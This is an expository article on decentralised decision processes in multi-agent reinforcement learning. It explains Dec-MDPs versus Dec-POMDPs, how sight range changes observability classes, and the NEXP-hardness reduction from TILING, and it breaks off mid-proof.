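# Dec-MDPs, Dec-POMDPs and Observation Range in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

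## Background: decision processes, observations and policies for a team

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team whose members share one goal but each act on their own partial view of the world. It comes from control theory and operations research. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, mention uses such as planetary rovers choosing which samples to collect and network routers forwarding packets while connected only to their neighbours.

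The model extends two simpler models of a single decision maker, and a small warehouse can illustrate all three. Two dead-end aisles open onto a loading dock. Bays 1 to 5 line the left aisle and bays 6 to 10 the right, with bays 1 and 6 nearest the dock. A crate is equally likely to be in any of the ten bays, and robots start at the dock and must find and lift it.

### One robot that sees everything

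A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent that always sees the state, meaning everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. With a single robot, a state consists of the robot's position (ten bays or the dock) and the crate's bay. This gives 110 states, plus one for the finished job. The robot can drive one place in either direction or lift. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, if the wheels slip one time in ten, driving inward from bay 3 leads to bay 4 with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot at bay 3 with probability 0.1. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step, say 10 for lifting the crate and −1 for anything else.

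The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the task lasts, and the return is the sum of the rewards over those steps. For tasks with no fixed end, the return multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, which keeps the sum finite. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

What makes the process "Markov" is that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier:

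$$P(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a^t, s^{t-1}, a^{t-1}, \dots) = P(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a^t).$$

How the robot reached bay 3 does not affect where it can go next, so it needs no memory. A policy that maps the current state to an action, or the state and the number of steps left if the horizon is fixed, can do as well as any other.

### One robot with a short-range sensor

Oliehoek and colleagues distinguish two ways in which real sensors fall short of this. A noisy sensor sometimes returns a wrong reading. A limited sensor returns the same reading for different states, as a laser range-finder does when an object lies outside its field of view. This becomes a problem, known as perceptual aliasing, when those states require different actions.

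A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(o \mid a, s')$, the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Suppose the robot always knows its own position, but its sensor covers only the bay where it stands. At bay 3, the robot observes "bay 3, empty" whether the crate is in bay 4 or bay 9.

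The robot can still reason about what it has not seen. Its belief $b$ is a probability distribution over states, and Bayes' rule updates it after each action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the new reading is taken into account. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the new reading is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the warehouse, the belief starts at 1/10 for each bay. Finding bay 1 empty reduces its probability to zero and raises the other nine to 1/9 each. After four bays have been found empty, the remaining six each have probability 1/6.

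Karl Johan Åström proved in 1965 that this distribution is a sufficient statistic for the history. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009) explain in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the agent can update its belief and then delete the observations from memory. A POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP is harder to solve because there are infinitely many beliefs, but the agent can act on a compact summary of its history.

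### Two robots and one reward

Now let the crate be so heavy that two robots have to lift it together. Formally, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle,$$

where $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A_i$ and $\Omega_i$ the actions and observations available to agent $i$. Transitions and rewards now depend on the joint action, one action per agent, and the observation function gives the probability of a joint observation, one observation per agent. At every step all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own component of the joint observation and nothing else. Neither robot sees what the other did or read, unless its own sensor happens to pick it up.

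The team shares a single reward, which defines the task. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that agents do not observe this reward while they act, because it could reveal information about the state that their sensors did not supply. If a robot could detect that a lift at the far end of the warehouse had earned a reward, the model would have to include that information in the robot's observations.

At one extreme, each agent's own observation identifies the state (individual observability), and the problem is a multi-agent MDP (MMDP). At the other, the observations carry no information, and the agents can do no better than an open-loop policy, which fixes each agent's action at every time step in advance. Most problems of interest lie between the two. One example is the decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP), in which the agents' current observations together always determine the state.

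An agent in this middle ground has only its local history to go on, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. It begins with a first observation and grows by one action and one observation per step:

$$h_i^0 = (o_i^0), \qquad h_i^{t+1} = (h_i^t, a_i^t, o_i^{t+1}).$$

A local policy $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One can draw it as a tree: the root holds the first action, each possible observation is a branch, and each branch leads to the next action. A joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n \rangle$ holds one local policy per agent, and its value is the expected return when the starting state follows the distribution $b^0$:

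$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, b^0}\left[R(s^0, a^0) + R(s^1, a^1) + \dots + R(s^{H-1}, a^{H-1})\right].$$

Value is defined for the joint policy, not for each agent's policy separately. For example, searching the left aisle first is a good rule for a robot whose teammate starts on the right, but wasteful if the teammate also starts on the left. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, with a finite horizon, at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. An agent with a deterministic policy can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, so it doesn't need to store them.

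A central planner can still use the full model to compute the whole joint policy beforehand. The restriction applies during execution, when each robot follows its own part of the policy and must choose actions based only on its local history.

### Why the single agent's belief does not carry over

Giving each robot a belief is not enough to extend the earlier approach to a team. In a simple joint policy, robot A works its way into the left aisle, robot B works its way into the right, and whichever finds the crate waits beside it. In this example, the wheels never slip, and after four steps A has looked into bays 1 to 4 and found nothing.

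Someone who could see both histories would know what A should do. If B has looked into bays 6 to 9 and found nothing either, the crate is in bay 5 or bay 10, with probability 1/2 each, and A should look into bay 5. If B is standing next to the crate in bay 7, A should turn round at once. But A's history is the same in both cases, so its policy has to prescribe the same action in both.

The pooled distribution is the joint belief. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) writes its update in the same form as the single agent's, with the joint action and joint observation in place of the individual ones. A cannot compute this update alone because it does not have B's readings and actions. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues) notes that if the robots could exchange everything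 instantly, with no penalty for communicating, the team could treat its problem as an ordinary POMDP. The team might still be uncertain about the state. For example, two robots whose pooled readings show that eight bays are empty still do not know which of the last two holds the crate.

Because A knows B's policy, it can still work out that B has either found the crate in one of bays 6 to 9 and stopped there, or checked all four without finding it. From A's point of view, the crate could be in any of six bays, and B would have found it by now in four of them, so the chance that B is waiting beside it is 4/6, or two in three. This is a kind of belief, but it covers what B has seen as well as the state of the warehouse. More generally, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains, when the teammates' policies are fixed, one agent faces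 a POMDP in which each hidden state consists of the team's state and the other agents' histories.

B's policy is not fixed while the planner is still searching for the best joint policy, so A's belief about B's history changes with each candidate policy. Each robot could instead model the other, but B's model of A would then contain A's model of B, and so on without end. For the general Dec-POMDP, Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that no shortcut like the single-agent one is available, and that policies must remain mappings from whole histories to actions.

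### Learning a joint policy

So far the planner has known $T$, $O$ and $R$. In reinforcement learning the algorithm does not, and has to find good behaviour by trial and error, from the rewards that follow its actions. Value-based methods estimate a number $Q(h,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ at history $h$, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best known of them, corrects the estimate after every step by mixing in a fresh one, $y$:

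$$Q_{\text{new}}(h,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q(h,a) + \alpha\, y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $h'$ the history extended by the new action and observation, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy itself in the direction that raises the return. Many of them pair the policy, called the actor, with a critic, a learned value estimate that scores what the actor does. Beliefs seldom appear in either family, because computing one requires the transition and observation probabilities that the learner lacks.

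Most learning methods for teams use centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the joint history, the joint action and often the state, provided that the policies it produces run on local histories alone. The robots could train with a critic that receives the crate's position as input, and the designer would discard the critic before sending them into the warehouse. Amato observes that CTDE has no formal definition, and applies the term to any method that uses information or coordination in training that the agents lack at execution.

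Extra information in training can mislead as well as help. Suppose B is waiting with the crate in bay 7 and A is at bay 3. A may be on its way in, with two bays still to check, or on its way out to join B, and the expected return differs between the two cases. A critic that takes only the state as input assigns both cases the same value, which averages over their returns. Amato calls such critics unsound under partial observability because they can be arbitrarily wrong. A critic that takes both the state and the histories as input avoids this bias.

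The same two moments at bay 3 illustrate the difference between reactive and recurrent policies. A reactive policy, usually a feed-forward network, uses only the current observation. If it is deterministic, it must respond to "bay 3, empty" the same way every time, so it cannot send a robot to the end of a dead-end aisle and bring it back out. Reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, but they do well when past observations add little useful information. A recurrent policy uses a network with an internal state, which it updates with each observation to summarize the local history. The summary may leave out relevant information, because the network has to learn which past observations matter from a reward signal that is often sparse. Amato considers recurrence alone usually insufficient for this.

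Six algorithms recur in the research on limited observation:

- **IQL** (independent Q-learning) trains each agent by Q-learning on its own history and treats the teammates as part of the environment.
- **VDN** (value decomposition networks) learns one Q-function per agent, so that their sum approximates the team's joint value.
- **QMIX** replaces the sum with a learned mixing network that can read the state during training, and in which a higher value for one agent never lowers the joint value.
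- **QPLEX** relaxes that restriction, with the aim of representing any joint value function whose best joint action consists of each agent's own best action.
- **IPPO** (independent proximal policy optimisation) gives each agent an actor and a critic that both use local histories, and limits how far a single update can move the policy; in practice the agents usually share one network.
- **MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) makes the same limited updates with a central critic.

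### Sight range

The observation function determines how much of the warehouse a robot sees, so a designer can make this an adjustable parameter. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Wu and Wu, 2025) writes the observation of agent $n_i$ in state $s$ as $Z(s, n_i, d)$, where $d$ is the sight range. On a grid, a range of 1 gives the agent a window of three by three cells centred on itself, and a range of 2 gives five by five. A longer range usually covers everything that a shorter one does, but the paper notes that it need not, because $d$ may stand for different sensor designs, each with its own shape of coverage.

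Changing $d$ alters the agents' local histories, and therefore the policies available to them. It does not affect the states, actions, transitions or rewards, or any state information that a central critic uses during training.

If the range of the robots above is raised from 0 to 1, each also sees one place further in every direction. A sees into bays 1 and 6 from the dock, and after four steps under the same joint policy it is at bay 4 and has seen its whole aisle. If all the bays it has seen were empty, the crate is in one of bays 7 to 10. B has seen into all four by then, so A can be certain that B has found the crate, but not in which bay. At a range of 0, A could only give this a probability of two in three. At a range of 10, each robot sees every bay and the other robot from wherever it stands, so the task is an MMDP.

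## What separates a Dec-MDP from a Dec-POMDP

Suppose the two warehouse robots have a sight range of 0, stand at bays 3 and 8, and see no crate. Their pooled readings would rule out those two bays but leave eight where the crate could be. In a Dec-MDP, the pooled readings would always identify the state. The distinction goes back to *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002), which defines the Dec-MDP as a special case of the Dec-POMDP.

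### The mapping J

For two agents, their Dec-POMDP is a tuple

$$\langle S, A_1, A_2, P, R, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, O, T, K \rangle.$$

Most of this notation is familiar, but $P$ now stands for the transition probabilities and $T$ for the horizon. The number $K$ is a reward threshold that turns the search for the best joint policy into a yes-or-no question (can any joint policy earn at least $K$?), the form used in complexity theory. The entry $O(s, a_1, a_2, s', o_1, o_2)$ is the probability that agent 1 observes $o_1$ and agent 2 observes $o_2$ when their actions take the process from state $s$ to state $s'$.

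A Dec-POMDP is jointly observable if there is a mapping $J: \Omega_1 \times \Omega_2 \to S$ such that

$$O(s, a_1, a_2, s', o_1, o_2) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; J(o_1, o_2) = s'.$$

In words, if a pair of observations can occur on arrival in $s'$, then $J$ maps that pair to $s'$. A Dec-MDP is a jointly observable Dec-POMDP. With more than two agents, $J$ takes one observation from each.

$J$ uses only current observations. Two robots with a range of 0 might search nine bays between them and conclude that the crate is in the tenth, but only by remembering earlier observations. The warehouse is therefore not a Dec-MDP at that range, even though the team can sometimes work out the state.

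$J$ also has to be right every time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. If both signals point left, the victim is behind the left door with probability

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.941.$$

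That is good evidence, but the same pair of signals can also occur when the victim is on the right, so no $J$ exists. Garrido-Merchán then makes the problem jointly observable by raising the accuracy to 1. But this also lets each rescuer identify the correct door without the other's signal, so the problem is an MMDP as well.

In a Dec-MDP where neither rescuer knows the door, their signals have to complement each other. Suppose a device tosses a fair coin and shows the result to rescuer 1. Rescuer 2 sees a green light if the coin shows heads and the victim is on the left, or if it shows tails and the victim is on the right. Otherwise the light is red. The coin and the light together always identify the door, but neither gives any information about it alone, because heads and tails are equally likely whichever door the victim is behind, and so are green and red.

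In one of Garrido-Merchán's versions, the team scores 10 if both rescuers enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one and −2 if they split up. With the noisy signals, the best strategy is for each rescuer to follow their own signal, which gives an expected score of 5.36. With the coin and the light, they can do no better than agree on a door in advance, which gives an expected score of 0, although they would score 10 every time if each saw both signals. The team therefore does worse in the Dec-MDP. Joint observability means that the agents' combined observations reveal the state, but each agent has to act on its own observations alone.

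### The observability ladder

Individual observability is a stronger condition than joint observability. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) defines it with a separate mapping $F_i: \Omega_i \to S$ for each agent, such that $F_i(o_i) = s'$ whenever $o_i$ can occur on arrival in $s'$. Any one of these mappings can serve as $J$, since $J$ can ignore the other agents' observations. Every MMDP is therefore a Dec-MDP, and every Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP by definition.

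| What always identifies the current state | Model | The same model with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own observation | MMDP | MDP |
| All agents' observations together | Dec-MDP | MDP |
| No guarantee | Dec-POMDP | POMDP |

The last column follows from the definitions. A single agent's observation is also the joint observation, so $J$ and $F_1$ are the same mapping, and the MMDP and Dec-MDP both reduce to an ordinary MDP. Without the guarantee that this observation determines the state, the agent faces a POMDP. Knowing the state individually differs from knowing it jointly only when there are at least two agents.

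Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, describe the same levels of observability by which states each observation rules out. Under "collective observability", every combined observation has zero probability in all states but one. Under "individual observability", the same is true of every observation of each agent. "Non-observability" is the opposite extreme, where agents can use only open-loop policies.

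Authors disagree about what "collective partial observability" means. For Pynadath and Tambe, it is the general case with no assumptions, so it includes collectively observable tasks. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, equate their "partial observability" with this term, but define it as the case where the combined observations do not determine the state. A Dec-MDP is therefore collectively partially observable only under the first definition. "Dec-POMDP" is also used in two ways. Strictly, it covers every level of observability, but people often use it only for tasks that are not Dec-MDPs.

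Whether a task is a Dec-MDP also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots on a grid that try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot observes its own coordinates but cannot see the other robot. If the state consists only of the two positions, the task is a Dec-MDP, because the two observations together give the state. If the state also includes terrain features that neither robot can sense, the mapping $J$ from joint observations to states no longer exists, and the task is no longer a Dec-MDP, even though the robots have the same sensors.

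Each robot in this example knows its own position exactly. Goldman and Zilberstein call this local full observability, and joint observability does not imply it. If each robot instead had a camera that showed only the other robot's position, the two pictures together would give both positions, so the task would still be a Dec-MDP, but neither robot would know its own position. The two properties together do not imply individual observability either, because a robot can read its own coordinates perfectly, in a team whose joint readings are complete, without knowing where its teammate is.

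### A corridor with six cells

Sight range can change which class a task belongs to, and a small example is enough to check every case. A corridor has six cells and always contains one food item. Agent 1 stays in cells 1 to 3 and agent 2 in cells 4 to 6. Each agent knows its own cell and sees everything within distance $r$, including its teammate. The food may be in any cell, even one that an agent occupies, so all $3 \times 3 \times 6 = 54$ states can occur.

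With a range of 4, each agent can work out the state alone. From cell 1, agent 1 sees cells 1 to 5, so if agent 2 or the food is not in view, it must be in cell 6. Agent 2 can infer what is in cell 1 in the same way when it is in cell 6. From every other cell, the agents see the whole corridor. The task is therefore an MMDP, and it remains one at longer ranges.

At a range of 3, agent 1 sees only cells 1 to 4 from cell 1, so it cannot tell whether agent 2 is in cell 5 or cell 6, and the task is no longer an MMDP. It is still a Dec-MDP, even at a range of 2, because an agent with that range sees all three cells of its own half from anywhere in that half. $J$ takes each agent's position from its own observation and the food's position from whichever agent sees it.

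A range of 1 is too short. Agents in cells 1 and 6 together see cells 1, 2, 5 and 6, so their observations are the same whether the food is in cell 3 or cell 4. The same problem arises when the agents are in cells 3 and 4, since neither sees cell 1 or cell 6. In the other seven arrangements, at most one cell is out of view, so the food's position can be determined from the pooled observations. But one ambiguous pair of observations is enough to rule out $J$, so the task is a Dec-POMDP and not a Dec-MDP. At a range of 0, the agents together see only two cells, and the food is usually in one of the other four.

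These thresholds depend on the food always being there. If it could disappear, agent 1 in cell 1 with a range of 4 would not know whether unseen food was in cell 6 or gone. The task would then be an MMDP only at a range of 5 or more, and a Dec-MDP at ranges of 2 to 4.

If the food is always present and both agents can move through the whole corridor, there are $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ states. At a range of 4, the earlier reasoning still applies to both agents wherever they stand, so the task is an MMDP. At a range of 3, both agents can stand in cell 1, where they see the same four cells. If the food is not in any of them, it is in cell 5 or cell 6, and combining the agents' identical views does not reveal which. Reducing the range from 4 to 3 therefore removes individual and joint observability at the same time.

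| Sight range $r$ | Each agent in its own half | Both agents roam |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | MMDP | MMDP |
| 2 or 3 | Dec-MDP | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP |
| 0 or 1 | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP |

If all agents have the same sight range, shortening it by one cell can turn a fully observable task directly into a Dec-POMDP in which even their combined observations are incomplete.

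The food makes the difference. Each agent's observation always includes its own cell, so if the state consisted only of the two agents' positions, the roaming version would be jointly observable at any range, even 0. The food's position is not automatically included, so at least one agent must see the food or see enough other cells to infer where it is. The difference also depends on the agents having equal ranges. If agent 1 has a range of 4 and agent 2 a range of 0, agent 1 knows the state and agent 2 usually does not. Agent 1's observation alone then makes the state jointly observable, so the roaming task is a Dec-MDP.

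### How the names mislead

Unlike the agent in an MDP, an individual agent in a Dec-MDP need not see the state. In the divided corridor at a range of 2, agent 1 in cell 1 sees nothing of the other half. It can tell whether the food is there, but not in which cell, and it does not know where agent 2 is. Its policy still has to map local histories to actions. If the agents could exchange their observations at every step without penalty, they would all know the state and the task would become an MMDP, but the model includes no such communication. Dec-MDPs also have the same worst-case complexity as Dec-POMDPs. Both are NEXP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time.

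The confusion can appear in a paper's notation even when its definition is right. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) models cooperative tasks as Dec-MDPs and correctly states that the joint observation determines the state. It then says the team's objective is to learn a joint policy $\pi(\mathbf{u}_t \mid s_t)$, where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the joint action. This may be just shorthand, but taken literally it is a policy for an MMDP or a central controller, because an agent that sees only part of the state cannot use a policy that takes the whole state as input.

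Papers on learning more often have the opposite problem, a label that is correct but uninformative. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) states that "Fully cooperative MARL is formulated as a Dec-POMDP" (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). *Coordination Matters* (2026) also models cooperative learning as a Dec-POMDP, but allows for full observability, where each agent observes the global state. This is consistent because an MMDP is a special case of a Dec-POMDP. Liao and colleagues have good reason to use the general model, since they vary the sight range and need one definition that covers every setting.

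A task can be a Dec-POMDP even if it hides nothing from the agents, or hides only things that make no difference to the best action. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a subclass of Dec-POMDPs, "surprisingly common in practice", in which agents see only local information but gain nothing in expected return from remembering past observations. An algorithm that does well on such tasks has solved Dec-POMDPs, but its score is no evidence that it can cope with missing information. To tell whether a task tests that ability, one has to look at the environment's observation function and at what the agents need to know.

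Many algorithms with a central critic give it all the agents' observations joined end to end. This vector is interchangeable with the state only in a Dec-MDP, where $J$ converts one into the other. In the corridor at a range of 1, with the agents in cells 1 and 6, the joined observations are the same whether the food is in cell 3 or cell 4, but the simulator's state is different.

Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) therefore distinguishes a critic $\hat V(\mathbf{h})$, which receives the joint history, from a critic $\hat V(\mathbf{h}, s)$, which also receives the state. In a Dec-MDP the state adds no information, since the latest joint observation in $\mathbf{h}$ already determines it, though it may be easier for a network to use. In other Dec-POMDPs the state can add information that no agent has observed. Giving the critic only the state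 is risky even in a Dec-MDP, because the agents still act on their memories.

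## Why seeing the whole state jointly does not lower the worst-case complexity

Seeing the state makes planning much easier for a single agent. When several agents see it only jointly, some problems become easier, but the hardest Dec-MDPs are still as hard to solve as the hardest Dec-POMDPs. The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a huge board into a Dec-MDP for two agents.

### Five classes of problems

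Complexity theory groups problems by how much time or memory they require as the input grows. A problem in this sense is an infinite set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least $K$. Five classes matter here, where $\ell$ is the length of the input and $k$ is a constant:

- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning about $\ell^k$ steps.
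- **NP** contains those that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial time. This is an imaginary computer that guesses correctly whenever it has a choice. An ordinary computer can quickly check such a guess, but may need very long to find it.
- **PSPACE** contains those that need only polynomial memory, however long the computation takes.
- **EXP** contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time, about $2^{\ell^k}$ steps.
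- **NEXP** contains those that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time.

Each class includes the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and such a translation is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would then solve every problem in the class quickly. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for that class.

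### One decision each

The first result of this kind for a team concerns a single decision. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) considers two agents who each make one observation and then choose one option, without communicating. For every pair of observations, a table lists the acceptable pairs of choices. The question is whether the agents can fix their rules in advance so that their choices are always acceptable.

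In a map-colouring example, two agents each see the name of one country and pick one of three colours. They must pick the same colour if they see the same country, and different colours if they see neighbouring countries. The first condition forces the agents to use the same rule, and the second makes that rule a valid colouring of the map. Suitable rules therefore exist exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete.

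With two colours the question is easy, because the colour of one country determines the colours of its neighbours. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that, in general, the problem takes linear time if both agents have two options and is NP-complete if one has at least three and the other at least two.

This is already a Dec-MDP with one decision. The state can be the pair of observations, so the team jointly observes all of it, and the reward can be 0 for an acceptable pair of choices and −1 for any other. The problem is still NP-hard.

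### More than one step

In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis classified the single-agent models in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. Bernstein and colleagues added the decentralised models in a 2000 conference paper and settled the last open case in the 2002 journal version.

| Model | Complexity when the horizon is shorter than the number of states |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP without any observations | NP-complete |
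| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete |

The second row shows that less information can make planning easier. An agent without observations needs only a list of actions, one per step, which is short enough to guess and check in polynomial time.

The results in the last two rows hold even with two agents, so the number of agents does not explain them. Adding agents does make the model larger. Garrido-Merchán calculates that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, all of which the transition table must cover. But if every agent sees the state, an algorithm can solve the task in time polynomial in the size of that table.

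The limit on the horizon matters because a short input can specify a very long task. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that without a limit, even finding an optimal policy for an MDP is EXP-complete when the input gives the horizon in binary. This settled a question open since 1987. For teams, the proof that the problems belong to NEXP relies on the limit, but NEXP-hardness holds either way because the general problem includes all the short-horizon cases.

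Proving membership in NEXP is the simpler half of proving NEXP-completeness. A nondeterministic machine guesses a joint policy, writes it down as one table per agent and checks its value. For example, an agent with two possible observations and ten steps has $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ observation histories after which it must act, so its table has 1,023 entries. The table grows exponentially with the horizon, but an exponential-time machine can still write it down. To check the policy's value, the machine goes through every sequence of joint observations, computes the belief after each one and works out the expected reward, which also takes exponential time.

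An ordinary computer has to search for the right table. With two actions, one agent has $2^{1023}$ possible tables and two agents have $2^{2046}$ possible pairs, a number with 616 digits. Trying them all takes doubly exponential time, which is roughly how Amato interprets NEXP-completeness in practice.

A single agent in a POMDP has equally large tables, but a planner can fill them in one history at a time. The agent's best action after finding bay 1 empty does not depend on what it would have done after finding the crate there. In a team, an agent's action after one history has to suit every history its teammate may have had. Each of those may be compatible with several of the first agent's histories, so the planner cannot choose the entries separately.

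### The gap in the first proof

Bernstein and colleagues use a NEXP-complete puzzle called TILING to show that these problems are NEXP-hard. Its input is a board size $n$, a set of tile types, a list of pairs that may lie side by side and a list of pairs that may lie one above the other. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill an $n \times n$ board so that every pair of neighbours is on the matching list and the corner $(0,0)$ holds a tile of type 0. The input gives $n$ in binary, so 21 digits can specify a board with $2^{20}$ cells on each side, or about 1.1 trillion cells.

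The reduction in the conference paper resembles the map example. The environment draws two cells at random, one bit at a time, and each agent sees the bits of one cell. Each agent then names a tile for its cell, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to a consistent tiling. The agents can rule out a loss only if a consistent tiling exists and they both follow it. For the board with 1.1 trillion cells, the horizon is only 80 steps.

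Checking the tiles requires knowing whether the two cells are identical or adjacent. The environment computes this while drawing the bits and stores the result in the state, where neither agent can see it, so the task is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP.

A two-agent task becomes jointly observable if we add a third agent that observes the whole state but has only one action and no influence on anything. The two agents whose choices matter still know no more than before. Adding such an agent to a POMDP turns it into a two-agent Dec-MDP, so the two-agent case was known to be PSPACE-hard. Whether it was also NEXP-hard remained open in 2000.

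The reduction would fail if the two agents were simply shown how their cells are related before they answered. Suppose tiles are white (type 0) or black, tiles one above the other must match, and the only pair allowed side by side is white on the left and black on the right. No tile can lie to the right of a black one, so a board with more than two columns has no consistent tiling. But agents who knew how their cells were related could still answer without ever losing a point. Agent 1 could always say white, and agent 2 could say black if its cell was directly to the right of agent 1's and white otherwise.

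### The five phases of the new reduction

In the journal version, the agents therefore name their tiles first, and the process computes how the cells are related afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate this with a four-by-four board. One simple rule is that neighbouring tiles must have different colours, which makes the consistent tiling a chessboard with white at $(0,0)$.

Each cell has a four-bit address, two bits for the column and then two for the row, with the lowest bit first in each pair. In the example, agent 1 receives cell $(1,1)$, with address 1010, and agent 2 receives cell $(2,1)$, with address 0110. Every reward is 0 or −1 and the threshold $K$ is 0, so a joint policy succeeds only if it never receives a reward of −1.

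In the **select** phase, the process chooses one bit of each agent's future address to check later and fixes its value. Here it chooses agent 1's third bit and agent 2's second bit and sets both to 1. Each agent sees only the choice that concerns its teammate. Agent 1 therefore knows that agent 2's second bit will be 1, but not which of its own bits the process will check.

In the **generate** phase, the process draws the other bits at random and reveals each address to its agent one bit at a time. It keeps only the two bits chosen earlier. The agents can remember their whole addresses because their policies depend on their histories.

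The process cannot store a whole address because the reduction must be efficient and the transition table lists every state. For the board with 1.1 trillion cells, storing one address would require 1.1 trillion versions of the state. Storing one bit and its position requires only 80, two for each of the 40 positions.

In the **query** phase, each agent names a tile for its cell. The process stores both tiles, and each agent sees only its own. In the example, agent 1 names white and agent 2 names black.

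The process now needs information about how the cells are related, but it no longer has the addresses. In the **echo** phase, the agents therefore repeat the addresses, one bit per step. If an agent gets the checked bit wrong, the team loses a point.

A small automaton compares the two addresses as the bits arrive. It does not need to store them, because adding one to a binary number changes the bits in a simple pattern. Starting from the lowest bit, ones turn into zeros until the first zero turns into a one, and the remaining bits stay the same. In the example, the pairs of bits are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0). The first two pairs show that agent 2's column number is one higher, and the last two show that the rows are the same. Both agents can see the automaton's state, but it is too late for them to change their tiles.

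In the **test** phase, the process checks the stored tiles. If the cells are the same, the tiles must match, and at $(0,0)$ both must be of type 0. If agent 2's cell is the next one after agent 1's in the same row or column, the tiles must be a pair on the relevant list. In all other cases, any tiles are allowed. White and black are allowed side by side, so the team in the example loses nothing.

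The whole run takes 12 steps. In general it takes $4 \log_2 n + 4$, or 84 for the board with 1.1 trillion cells. The two agents' observations together cover the entire state throughout:

| Part of the state | Observed by |
|---|---|
| Phase, step within the phase, automaton's state, whether all echoed bits so far are zero | Both agents |
| Position and value of agent 2's checked bit, agent 1's latest address bit, agent 1's tile | Agent 1 |
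| Position and value of agent 1's checked bit, agent 2's latest address bit, agent 2's tile | Agent 2 |

The observations contain no noise, so the mapping $J$ only has to combine these parts. It need not recover the full addresses, because they are not in the state. The checked bits are in the state, so at least one agent has to see each of them. If an agent could see which of its own bits the process would check, it could repeat that bit correctly and lie about the others. The reduction therefore shows each checked bit to the other agent.

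### Why only a consistent tiling avoids losses

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance, name the tiles it prescribes and repeat their addresses truthfully. Their expected reward is then 0. Finding the tiling might take a very long time, but the question is only whether a suitable joint policy exists.

The converse is harder to prove. Bernstein and colleagues make three claims about any joint policy with an expected reward of 0. No step earns a positive reward, so such a policy has no chance of losing a point.

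**The agents repeat their addresses truthfully.** Suppose agent 1 is the first to give a false bit. It does not know which of its four bits the process will check, so there is a one-in-four chance that the process will check the false one. Agent 2 knows which bit will be checked, but it could tell agent 1 only by changing its own echoes, which have all been truthful so far. Giving a false bit therefore risks losing a point, and the policy must not lose any.

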